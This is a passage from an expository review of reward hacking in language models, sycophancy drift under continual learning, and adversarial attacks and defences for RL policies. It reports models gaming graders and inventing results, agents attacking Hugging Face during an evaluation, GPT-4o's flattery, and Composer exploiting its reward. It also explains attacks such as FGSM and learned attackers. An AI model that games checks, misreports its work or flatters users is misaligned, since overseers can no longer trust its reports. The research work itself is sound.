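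*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) comes closer to an experiment on capability. It trained models on a fake reward that they could exploit by using the word "absolutely". Models that write out their reasoning before they reply exploited it sooner than models that reply at once, but both kinds ended near the maximum. With a realistic reward, the reasoning models also developed somewhat more bad habits. The rate of replies containing self-praise rose by 0.22 during training for the reasoning models and by 0.11 for the others.

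It is hard to predict when reward hacking will become common during training, even from how often a model hacks at the start. *SimHack* (2026) defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled attempts hack. In its coding experiments, models that hacked more often at the start did not necessarily reach this point earlier.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 finished models on multi-step office and programming tasks that each had an honest solution and some shortcuts. One task was to find certain entries in a large log, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 took two, because it found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader and copied them. Another task was to train and evaluate a classifier. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking program, found that it never opened the trained model, and submitted invented accuracy figures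 with an empty file.

R1-Zero took shortcuts in 13.9% of cases, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3. Both started from the same base model, but DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning and V3 mainly on examples. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning encourages shortcuts, though the training procedures also differed in other ways. The breakdown by type of task is less reliable. Thaman describes about 60 scored steps per model for each type, so a single shortcut would give a rate of 1.7%, and the reported rates of 0.4% to 0.8% for V3 can't come from simple counts.

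Exploits also became more common as Thaman joined more steps into one task, rising sharply at the fifth step, the first whose result the model could not check for itself. Where its written reasoning was available, the model usually presented the exploit as a sensible way to save time, and 72% of exploits came with a justification of this kind.

Learning to hack the reward in one task may affect a model's behaviour in others. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied this at Anthropic, in the company's production training environments. In Thaman's summary, a model that learned to hack its reward in coding tasks went on to show broad misalignment in some evaluations, including sabotage and pretending to share its developers' aims. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) supports this with a separate experiment, in which misalignment scores rose clearly when reward hacking began and did not rise in runs that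 never learned to hack. A wrong reward in one task could therefore damage a language model's behaviour in tasks where the reward was right. A controller with a single job does not have this risk.

### A score that depends on how one counts cheating

Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In an evaluation published in June, METR (2026) detected cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

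| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

All three estimates come from the same evaluation, and the highest is more than 20 times the lowest. Counting a cheating attempt as a success treats the proxy as accurate. Counting it as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, but nobody knows whether that is true. Discarding the attempts avoids both assumptions but leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the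 right to review the post before publication, and METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.

About two weeks later, in July 2026, reward hacking had consequences outside a test when agents that OpenAI was evaluating on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two reports from August agree that the agents were trying to cheat on their evaluation but differ on their immediate aim. OpenAI's technical report says that they were looking for solutions to their tasks, and that similar cheating had earned reward and become more common during training. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which drew on about 1,300 records of the agents' reasoning and actions, concludes that they mainly wanted to understand how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. They believed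 that the scorer would check how they had reached an answer, but METR understands that OpenAI had not built such a check, so the agents may have been optimising against a scorer they had imagined. Both reports connect the cheating with tasks that may have had no honest solution. In OpenAI's own tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Only OpenAI has described what happened in training, which METR's investigation did not cover.

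### Do more capable agents hack more?

Pan and colleagues kept the reward fixed and changed one thing about an agent at a time. Comparisons between finished language models give mixed results, and these models also differ in how hard their developers worked to stop them cheating.

In Thaman's benchmark, the model with the heavier emphasis on reasoning and reinforcement learning had the higher exploit rate within each of the four companies tested. But models of about the same ability can have very different exploit rates. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 88.5% of tasks with no detected exploits, while o3 succeeded in 87.9% with an exploit rate of 11.8%.

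*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found no significant trend over time in how often models hacked on 154 hard programming problems. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the rate fell as ability rose. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to build 30 programs, from a small text parser to an operating system, and gave them tests of each feature separately. All the models passed nearly all of these visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on hidden tests that used the features in combination.

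Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap between visible and hidden scores as reward hacking, which is too broad. One agent's 2,900-line "compiler" was plainly a hack, because it only looked up memorised test inputs. An agent whose features work separately but fail together may just be a poor programmer. Weak models write worse code, so this measure would make them look like worse hackers even if they never tried to cheat. The gap also widened as programs got larger. Among the worst tenth of runs, it grew by 27 or 28 percentage points (the paper gives both figures) for each tenfold increase in size, although the fit is loose, with an R² of 0.21.

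Difficulty probably explains much of the disagreement. On a fixed set of problems, a better model finds more honest solutions and has less reason to cheat. Gabor and colleagues warn that models may now be hacking harder tasks instead. Nine of their problems had faulty or arbitrary tests that even a correct program could fail. OpenAI's coding agent wrote in the expected answers on four of these nine problems, compared with one of the other 145.

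Thaman tested the effect of difficulty by making the honest solution longer while leaving the shortcuts unchanged. When the median honest solution went from 12 steps to 23, exploit rates rose for all 13 models. The rate for o3 rose from 11.8% to 19.6%, and the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from zero to 1.2%, which on its own could be chance. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) also found that hacking increased with difficulty for most of the five models it tested. The claim that more capable agents hack more is therefore best supported when only the agent's capability changes. Across models from different developers, training against cheating and task difficulty matter at least as much as capability, and a model that doesn't cheat on easy tasks may still cheat on hard ones.

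### What reduces hacking

The simplest remedy is to make the shortcuts harder to take. When Thaman protected the grading files, checked each step and restricted what the models could read, the exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8% on average. Task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the models had rarely needed the shortcuts. No single measure reduced exploits by more than 41.5%. Thaman expects these measures to work less well as models get better at finding subtle exploits.

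*Hack-Verifiable Environments* found that telling models to obey the rules also reduced hacking but did not end it. OpenAI reports a much larger effect with the instructions and software it uses for customers. In preliminary experiments, attempts to break into computer systems during its cybersecurity evaluation fell more than a hundredfold.

Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this setting. The aim is for the model to learn to hack without learning that it is the kind of model that breaks rules. The method does not correct the reward. In *Shallow Beliefs*, models trained this way still hacked, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never hacked. Teaching a model the same belief beforehand, through documents written for the purpose, did not protect it from misalignment, even though the model expressed the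 belief when asked.

Published hacking rates for current models vary so much from test to test that a single figure means little. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time on a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the security company Gray Swan measured 4.1% for the same model. The ranking seems steadier than the rates, since models from Google and xAI cheated in more than half of cases on both tests.

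A third benchmark, still in development, puts Opus 5.5 at about 30%. The same source, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), also reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts in one environment designed to tempt models. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered the previous version's rate only slightly, from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. peralice calls these results very tentative, and they come from a single environment. If the effect is real, a test that the model can recognise as a test will underestimate how often it cheats in ordinary use.

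## Policies that keep learning after deployment

In ordinary training, developers choose the tasks, and a policy can exploit an error in the reward only in the situations those tasks contain. When training continues after deployment, the policy's own behaviour produces much of the data for its next update. Over time, the policy can also change the people and equipment that respond to it. An error in the reward can therefore lead the policy to change its environment in ways that make the error more harmful.

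Suppose the office controller retrains every night on the day's readings. Its reward still leaves out humidity, so the offices turn clammy. Some people open their windows, letting in warm air. Each degree of cooling then takes more energy, so the next update reduces cooling slightly to get a better balance between energy and temperature. The offices become clammier and more windows open. The reward has not changed, and each update was a reasonable response to that day's data. A frozen controller would also have led people to open windows, but its policy would not have changed in response.

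### Twenty updates that each add a little flattery

Suppose half of a language model's replies flatter the user, and users' ratings give those replies an extra reward b of 0.02. Each update tries to raise the reward but pays a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. Developers usually measure that distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between a reply's new and old probabilities, taken over the replies the new policy writes. Let p₀ be the share of flattering replies under the reference and p the share after the update. If the replies are otherwise equally good, the update maximises

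bp − β[p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))]

where β sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum the slope is zero, which gives

p/(1 − p) = e^(b/β) × p₀/(1 − p₀)

*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) states the general rule that the best update multiplies each outcome's probability by e^(reward/β) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With β = 0.1, the odds of flattery grow by a factor of e^0.2, or about 1.22, which raises its share from 50% to 55%.

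The effect of later updates depends on which policy is the reference. If each update measures distance from the previous version, the odds grow by the same factor each time and reach e⁴, or about 55 to 1, after twenty updates. If each update measures distance from the original policy, the problem and its solution are the same each time, so the odds stay where the first update left them. The last column of the table shows the case where the original policy is still the reference but users grow used to flattery, which is assumed to raise the extra reward by 10% after each update.

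| Updates | Previous version as reference | Original as reference | Original as reference, growing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 5 | 73% | 55% | 57% |
| 10 | 88% | 55% | 62% |
| 20 | 98% | 55% | 77% |

A fixed reference therefore limits the shift only while the reward error stays the same size. In the last column, the share passes 99% by the fortieth update.

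Recommender systems may create this kind of growth. Behdin and colleagues give the example of a system that changes its users' preferences by repeatedly suggesting certain content. They offer no measurements, and the 10% in the table is only an illustration. The effect would be hard to see in the usual figures, because click rates could rise whether the system has learned users' preferences or changed them.

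Comparing each version with the one before can also hide the change. No update in the first column moves the share by more than five percentage points, and the KL divergence between successive versions never exceeds 0.005. But the divergence between the original and the twentieth version is 0.60.

### Fixed and moving references in practice

*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) draws a similar distinction between fixed and moving references. With a fixed reference, training searches for the best policy near the original. With a reference that moves every round, each step is limited but the total change is not, so training in effect optimizes the reward alone. Developers can have good reasons to use a moving reference. Zhang uses the version of the policy that collected the data, because that version is often several updates old in large training runs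 and using it removes the need for a separate reference model.

A fixed reference doesn't help much if the penalty for moving away from it is weak. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons about training language models, describes runs in which the reward rises steadily while the policy moves further from a frozen reference and its scores on separate test questions fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. It recommends a penalty weight β of at least 0.001, keeping the original reference, and stopping earlier if necessary. With β = 0.001, the extra reward of 0.02 would multiply the odds of flattery by e²⁰, about 485 million, if training reached its optimum, so the protection would have to come from stopping early.

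There is also evidence for moving the reference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that after i resets, the best policy is the same as with a fixed reference and a penalty of β/i, provided that each round reaches its optimum. Twenty resets at β = 0.1 therefore allow as much flattery as a fixed reference with a penalty of 0.005. In the paper's experiments, though, resetting the reference worked better than weakening the penalty, whether the penalty was weak from the start or reduced step by step. The paper suggests this is because each reset keeps the policy near a region where the reward model has so far been accurate. Resets don't bring this benefit if the policy is already in a bad region.

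In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated updates directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy trains on the scores of a reward model fitted to people's preferences. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of this with a small language model, collecting new preferences on the latest policy's answers in each round. A much larger reward model supplied these preferences in place of people.

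As the reward models learned from more data, their scores moved closer to the simulated people's, and the policies exploited them less. Keeping the preferences from all earlier rounds worked best. Policies were most robust when they restarted from the original policy each round. Those that continued from the previous round moved further and further from the original, exploited the reward model again in the second round and did not recover. Their average score from the simulated people stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds.

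Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to recover to falling entropy, meaning the policy's answers had become too uniform. A policy learns by comparing different behaviours, but in the flattery example only about two replies in a hundred are still plain after twenty updates. Even if users came to prefer plain replies, the data would contain few of them to learn from. The simulated people in the experiment never changed their preferences, so the experiment does not test what happens when a policy influences the people who judge it.

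### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Part of this loop occurred in ChatGPT. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of the episode. OpenAI trained, tested and released each version of GPT-4o instead of letting it learn continuously, and had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. But the new version was trained partly on users' reactions to ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's own behaviour had helped to produce the training data.

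OpenAI's update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with several other changes, including ones meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift toward flattery because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

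The company did not publish the weights, but invented ones show how easily this can happen. In this example, the main signal takes 0.1 off the reward for a flattering reply and the ratings add 0.3. With weights of 0.9 on the main signal and 0.1 on the ratings, flattery has a net reward of −0.06. Changing the weights to 0.7 and 0.3 raises the net reward to +0.02, the same as in the worked example, so training now favors flattery even though neither signal has changed.

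OpenAI's checks before release included standard test sets, hands-on sessions with expert testers, safety evaluations and a trial with a small number of users. The test sets generally gave good results and the trial users seemed to like the model, but none of the release tests measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good results and chose to launch, which it later called the wrong decision.

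The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since said it will test for flattery before releases and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials go well.

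The trial with users failed because it measured whether people liked the replies, which was much the same thing the ratings used in training had measured. A larger trial would have had the same flaw. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

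### The argument for continual learning

Behdin and colleagues argue for continued training only when the world is too complex for a policy to master in advance. Their argument doesn't apply to checkers, for example, which a program has provably solved.

Advocates of learning after deployment argue that a frozen policy will fall behind because its actions change the world, the world also changes independently, people revise their goals, and situations arise that training never covered. While the policy waits for engineers to notice the decline and retrain it, the reward signal goes unused.

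Behdin and colleagues compared a policy that keeps learning with frozen copies of it, using a simulated pendulum whose joint slowly rusts. The policy has to swing the pendulum up and hold it there, and it receives the position and speed but not the friction. One agent learned throughout a single run of 250,000 steps. The researchers copied its policy every 30,000 steps and ran the copies without further updates. The later copies did as well as the learner when there was no rust, but with rust their performance declined because they had not learned the larger forces that the stiffer joint required.

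This is a clear demonstration for a changing environment, but the reward is always correct, so it can't show whether a continual learner would keep its advantage when the reward is slightly wrong. Neural networks can also gradually lose the ability to learn during long training, even from varied data. Behdin and colleagues list this loss of plasticity among the problems that continual-learning methods have to solve, but their experiment avoids it because the agent used a simple linear model instead of a neural network.

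Their evidence from real products supports the usefulness of continued learning more strongly than its safety. In 2021, the ride-sharing company Lyft introduced a system for matching drivers with riders that updates itself from the outcomes of its matches, and reported more than $30 million in extra revenue a year. Before introducing it, Lyft ran long experiments that alternated between the old and new systems. Completed rides are also a better reward than approval ratings, because it is hard to count a ride that never took place as a success.

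The other product is Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes a simplified version of its reward. An accepted suggestion gets a reward of 0.75, a rejected one gets −0.25, and showing nothing gets zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so the policy should make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The training method needs data from the current policy, so Cursor released a new version and collected reactions to it every 1.5 to 2 hours.

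The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests was similar, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had far fewer bad ones to dismiss. This is an improvement, but Jain compares the new model only with the previous one. A fair test of continual learning would compare it with a model trained on the same reactions in a few large batches.

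### Reward hacks in a live product

Cursor later used the same approach for Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects users' reactions to the current version, converts them into rewards and updates the weights. Cursor then tests the new version and releases it if the tests show no significant decline. In a trial with users, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

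Composer also learned two ways of exploiting its reward. Cursor initially discarded any example containing an invalid tool request, such as a badly formed command, so the model learned to send broken requests on tasks it was likely to fail. If success scored 1 and failure scored −1, an attempt with a 30% chance of success would average −0.4, while a broken request would carry no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken requests as failures.

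The second exploit was harder to distinguish from good behaviour. The reward depended partly on the model's edits, so the model could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking the user a question instead of writing code. Asking is often appropriate when a request is unclear, but nothing in the reward discouraged the model from asking too often. The share of replies containing edits fell until Cursor noticed the decline in its monitoring and changed the reward.

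Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are more likely than a simulation to expose reward hacking, and that each attempt is in effect a bug report. This is convincing for broken requests and missing edits, which get in a programmer's way, but much less so for flattery, because the users in OpenAI's trial liked the model that flattered them.

### The argument for frozen policies

Engineers who freeze a policy know that they are still running the one they tested. They can also release it to a few users first and go back to a known version if something goes wrong. Behdin and colleagues argue that a frozen policy isn't reliably safer, because it either degrades or needs people to step in, and both carry risks. They are right about those risks, but that doesn't show that continual learning is less risky. They themselves advise operators to monitor a learning policy constantly and have a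 fallback policy that can take over if it misbehaves.

The GPT-4o update weakens both positions. Staged release did not stop a bad version from reaching the public, although having an earlier version to restore limited the damage to a few days. Behdin and colleagues restrict their argument to rewards that operators can trust, and give click-through rates and acceptance rates as examples of reliable feedback. These rates accurately record what users did, but so did the thumbs-up ratings in the GPT-4o update, which still rewarded the wrong behaviour.

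Frequent updates make such an error harder to undo. The problem with GPT-4o became clear about two days after the rollout. At Composer's fastest pace, nine more versions could have appeared in that time, each trained on reactions to the one before, and going back one version would have removed very little of the fault. Frequent updates are easier to justify when conditions change quickly, mistakes are easy to reverse and the reward is close to what the operator wants, as in matching drivers with riders.

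Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining is also a form of continual learning, in which people decide when to update. A series of frozen versions can therefore drift in the same way as a policy that updates every few hours, only more slowly. In either case, whether a release test catches the drift depends on which earlier version the new one is compared with. A test that allows flattery to rise by up to five percentage points over the previous version would pass all twenty updates in the worked example. If the comparison were with the original version, the same test would stop the second update, when flattery reaches 60%.

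## How policies are attacked and how adversarial training works

The errors described so far were unintentional, but an attacker chooses errors to cause harm. A defender therefore has to know the worst effect that an error of a given size can have, as well as its average effect.

### What an attacker can control

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by whether they target the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions or the policy. In a shared environment, an attacker can also act as an opponent. The table applies the main kinds of attack to the office building.

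| What the attacker controls | Example |
|---|---|
| Observations | Adds 0.2 degrees to the temperature reading |
| Actions | Changes the chilled-water setting on its way to the plant |
| Dynamics | Partly closes a valve, so that the same setting cools less |
| Rewards during training | Falsifies the energy meter that a retrained policy learns from |
| An opponent's behaviour | Runs another tenant's controller, which uses the same chillers |

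Falsified rewards can't affect a frozen policy, because it no longer uses rewards. An opponent can still harm the policy through its own actions alone, without access to the policy's sensors or software. In 2019, Adam Gleave and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train such opponents against frozen policies.

Most research on defences concerns altered observations. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, were the first to attack finished policies in this way. They used four Atari games and an attack called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes an input x to

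x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here J measures how unlikely the policy is to take the action it currently prefers. The sign of the gradient ∇ₓJ shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it makes that action less likely. The attack moves every pixel by ε in that direction.

The policy's input was four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. If all of them affect the decision equally, random errors mostly cancel and together have about √28,224 = 168 times the effect of a single error. An attacker who chooses the sign of each error so that they all push the same way gets 28,224 times the effect, which is about 168 times that of random noise of the same size.

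With pixel values between 0 and 1, an attack with an ε of 0.001 often cut the score by half or more. This change is about a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image, which is too small to see. But storing the altered frame as an 8-bit image would round the change away, so an attacker would have to alter the numbers inside the program. Huang and colleagues also attacked policies without access to their weights by computing the changes on another policy trained for the same game, though these attacks were usually weaker.

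### A decision process with false observations

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave this kind of attack its standard model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. In each true state s, the attacker shows the policy a false state ŝ from a set B(s), which represents the perturbation budget. For the office, B(s) contains every temperature reading within 0.2 degrees of the true one. The policy chooses its action from ŝ, but the building responds from s. The policy's value under the worst attack is

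V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [r + γV(s′)]

Without the minimum, and with ŝ equal to s, this is the usual formula for a policy's value.

If the policy is fixed, the attacker can treat the policy and the building as a single environment. The attacker observes the true state, supplies a false reading as its action, and receives the negative of the policy's reward. This is an ordinary Markov decision process, so an optimal attack exists and the attacker can look for it with reinforcement learning. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained attackers this way in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021). The attacker has to be able to run the policy but doesn't need its weights.

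The defender's problem is harder because each reading could come from several true states. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2020 that there may be no policy that does best in every state under attack, and that a policy that acts partly at random can beat every deterministic one. In one three-state example, an attacker who disguises each state as another reduces the normally optimal policy's total reward to zero, while a policy that ignores its observations and acts at random still earns some reward. Memory can also help, because earlier readings narrow down the possible true states.

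### Why planning ahead does more harm

Suppose the afternoon sun raises the office temperature by 1.7 degrees. The room normally starts at 22.0 and peaks at 23.7, so the second chiller stays off. An attacker who wants the policy to overcool as much as possible at every step adds 0.2 to every reading. The room then settles at 21.8 and peaks at 23.5. The altered reading still peaks at 23.7, so the second chiller stays off.

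An attacker who plans ahead subtracts 0.2 degrees from the temperature reading all morning, so the room settles at 22.2. When the room peaks at 23.9, the attacker adds 0.2 instead. The reading of 24.1 starts the second chiller, which then has to run for two hours. Both attackers have the same budget, but the one who plans ahead gives up immediate overcooling to bring the room closer to the threshold.

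In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) let attackers change each observation of a simulated running cheetah by up to 0.15. A policy trained with PPO had a return of 5,917 without an attack and 5,674 with random noise of that size. An attack that changed the action as much as possible at each step reduced the return to 3,821, and the strongest learned attack reduced it to −128. In similar tests in 2021, Zhang and colleagues found that learned attacks made robots run backwards, whereas an earlier attack had only stopped them.

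A learned attack can be weaker than one that simply follows the gradient. In the Atari game BankHeist, an ordinary policy scored 0 under projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats FGSM in small steps, and 102 under a learned attack.

### Making the policy less sensitive

Early defenders added attacked observations to the training data, a method borrowed from image classification. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, this raised the score under attack only from −21 to −5.

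In 2020, Zhang and colleagues instead penalised the policy for changing its action when an observation changes slightly. This is called smoothing. For each state visited in training, the algorithm looks for the observation in the budget that changes the policy's action probabilities most, then adds a penalty for that change:

loss = ordinary loss + κ · average over s of [max over ŝ in B(s) of D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ))]

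D measures the difference between the two sets of action probabilities, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. SA-DQN is the method for deep Q-networks (DQN), which replace the Q-learning table with a neural network.

A theorem supports the idea. If no allowed change alters the action probabilities by more than a total-variation distance of δ, the worst attack lowers the return by at most

2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R_max · δ

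where R_max is the largest reward in absolute value. For γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, this is about 19,800δ. The return can't exceed 100, so the bound is useful only if δ is below about 0.005. It justifies the penalty but rarely guarantees much.

Smoothing also doesn't determine which route the policy chooses. Nakanishi and colleagues give the example of a valley with a short, narrow bridge and a longer, wide one. In fog, the wide bridge is safer, but a smoothed policy may still choose the narrow one, where even a small steering error is fatal.

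### Training against a learned attacker

The 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues proposed alternating training with learned adversaries, or ATLA. It aims for the policy π with the highest return under the attacker ν that harms it most:

max over π of min over ν of J(π, ν)

1. Freeze the attacker and train the policy on the observations that the attacker alters.
2. Freeze the policy and train the attacker, using minus the policy's reward.
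3. Repeat until training ends.

Because the attacker plans ahead, the policy can learn to avoid the narrow bridge. However, the attacker must also train in the environment. In tests by Nakanishi and colleagues, ATLA used 10 million steps on the cheetah task, while PPO alone used 5 million. The policy may also adapt too closely to one attacker. A walking robot trained with PA-ATLA, a later version of the method, learned to hop on one leg. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) suggests that the hopping may be a sign of this problem.

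### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

Liang and colleagues' method, WocaR, estimates the harm an attacker could do without training one. For each state s, it finds the set A(s) of actions that some allowed false observation would make the policy take. A second value network then learns

Q_worst(s, a) = E[r + γ · min over a′ in A(s′) of Q_worst(s′, a′)]

In the office, at a true 22.0 degrees, an attacker can only change the water temperature slightly. At 23.9 degrees, A(s) also includes starting the second chiller, so the worst-case value is low. The policy can learn to cool earlier and avoid that temperature.

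The full objective is

loss = ordinary loss + κ₁ · worst-case loss + κ₂ · weighted smoothing

The worst-case loss falls when the policy chooses actions with a high Q_worst. The smoothing penalty has a larger weight in states where the best and worst actions differ most in value. In Pong, these are the states where the ball is near the paddle.

WocaR needs no extra interaction with the environment because it learns from data the policy has already collected. For a neural network, it can only approximate A(s), the set of actions the attacker can cause in state s. The approximation may include actions the attacker can't cause, so WocaR's estimates may be too pessimistic.

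For BankHeist, Liang and colleagues allowed changes of up to three brightness levels per pixel:

| Method | No attack | PGD | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 1,308 | 0 | 102 |
| SA-DQN | 1,245 | 1,176 | 489 |
| WocaR-DQN | 1,220 | 1,214 | 754 |

Smoothing alone nearly stops PGD attacks, but the learned attack still cuts the score by more than half. WocaR loses less, and its training took about 18 hours, compared with 35 for SA-DQN.

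### Cleaning the observations

Another approach is to correct the observation before the policy uses it. During training, a diffusion model learns to predict the noise added to clean observations. In deployment, it removes noise from each incoming observation in several steps.

DMBP, the Diffusion Model-Based Predictor, works this way with policies trained on recorded data. According to *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025), it withstands random noise and several attacks, but someone has to set the number of cleaning steps for each type and size of disturbance. The paper reports the best results from several numbers tried during testing, so an operator who doesn't know the attack might not match them. The paper also adds a separate forecasting step to remove constant offsets. An office reading shifted from 22.0 to 22.2 still looks normal, so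 a model that only removes unusual noise is unlikely to correct it.

*Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) combines cleaning with caution. Its DP-DQN method cleans the image, considers the true states s that could lie behind it, and chooses

a = argmax over a of [min over s of Q(s, a)]

This is the action with the best worst-case outcome. The diffusion model brought attacked observations closer to the true ones at all three attack strengths shown. Each extra cleaning step adds delay while the policy is running. Training also took about nine hours on a small grid task, longer than for SA-DQN or WocaR.

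### Adversarial training from stored experience

ATLA's attacker has to learn from data collected with the current policy, so each policy update makes its earlier data less useful. Nakanishi and colleagues avoid this with Virtual Alternative Training (VALT). Because the attacker's gain is the policy's loss, the policy's own value estimates can also be used to identify the most harmful false observations. VALT can therefore use the SAC algorithm, which learns from stored experience and needs far fewer steps than PPO.

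One version, VALT-SOFT, shows the false observation ŝ with a probability proportional to

p(ŝ | s) · e^(−V(s, ŝ)/β)

where p is uniform over the budget and V(s, ŝ) is the expected return if the policy sees ŝ in state s. This is the same form as the best update in the flattery example, with harm as the reward. VALT-SOFT shows harmful observations more often but doesn't always choose the worst. VALT-EPS instead mixes the worst observation it can find with random ones.

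Nakanishi and colleagues compared the methods on four simulated robots. Each cell gives the return without an attack, then the lowest average return under any attack. Most of the ATLA and VALT policies and all of the WocaR policies also used smoothing.

| Method | Steps, cheetah | Cheetah | Hopper | Walker | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5 million | 5,917 / −128 | 3,018 / 871 | 3,895 / 540 | 5,628 / −404 |
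| PPO with smoothing | 5 million | 5,613 / 2,839 | 3,617 / 1,528 | 4,323 / 281 | 5,543 / 3,196 |
| ATLA-PPO | 10 million | 5,082 / 3,504 | 3,484 / 1,806 | 3,948 / 2,359 | 5,433 / 2,408 |
| WocaR-PPO | 2 million | 4,388 / 1,566 | 3,689 / 1,575 | 4,579 / 3,791 | 5,501 / −637 |
| SAC | 1 million | 10,985 / −51 | 3,199 / 2,979 | 5,866 / 337 | 6,583 / −1,953 |
| SAC with smoothing | 1 million | 6,350 / 2,026 | 3,237 / 2,947 | 5,840 / 5,180 | 6,790 / 68 |
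| VALT-EPS | 1 million | 6,027 / 4,647 | 3,297 / 3,212 | 5,901 / 3,442 | 6,332 / 1,487 |
| VALT-SOFT | 1 million | 5,881 / 3,584 | 3,228 / 2,986 | 5,604 / 4,981 | 6,719 / 2,757 |

VALT-EPS had the best worst-case return on the cheetah and, by a very small margin, on the hopper. Plain smoothing did best on the walker with SAC and on the ant with PPO. VALT's clearest advantage is therefore that it takes fewer resources to train. WocaR failed badly on the ant, although Liang and colleagues had reported good results there. A defence that succeeds in its developers' tests may therefore not hold against other attackers.

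The amount of return a policy gives up for robustness also varies by task. On the cheetah, VALT-EPS's return without an attack is 45% lower than SAC's. If every attack is the worst one in the table, VALT-EPS has a higher average return only when more than 51% of episodes are attacked. On the walker, smoothing lowers SAC's return without an attack by only 26 points, and it raises the average return if one episode in 190 is attacked. An operator who can't accept even one bad episode would have reason to give up more return than these averages suggest.

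### Attacks that leave the task possible

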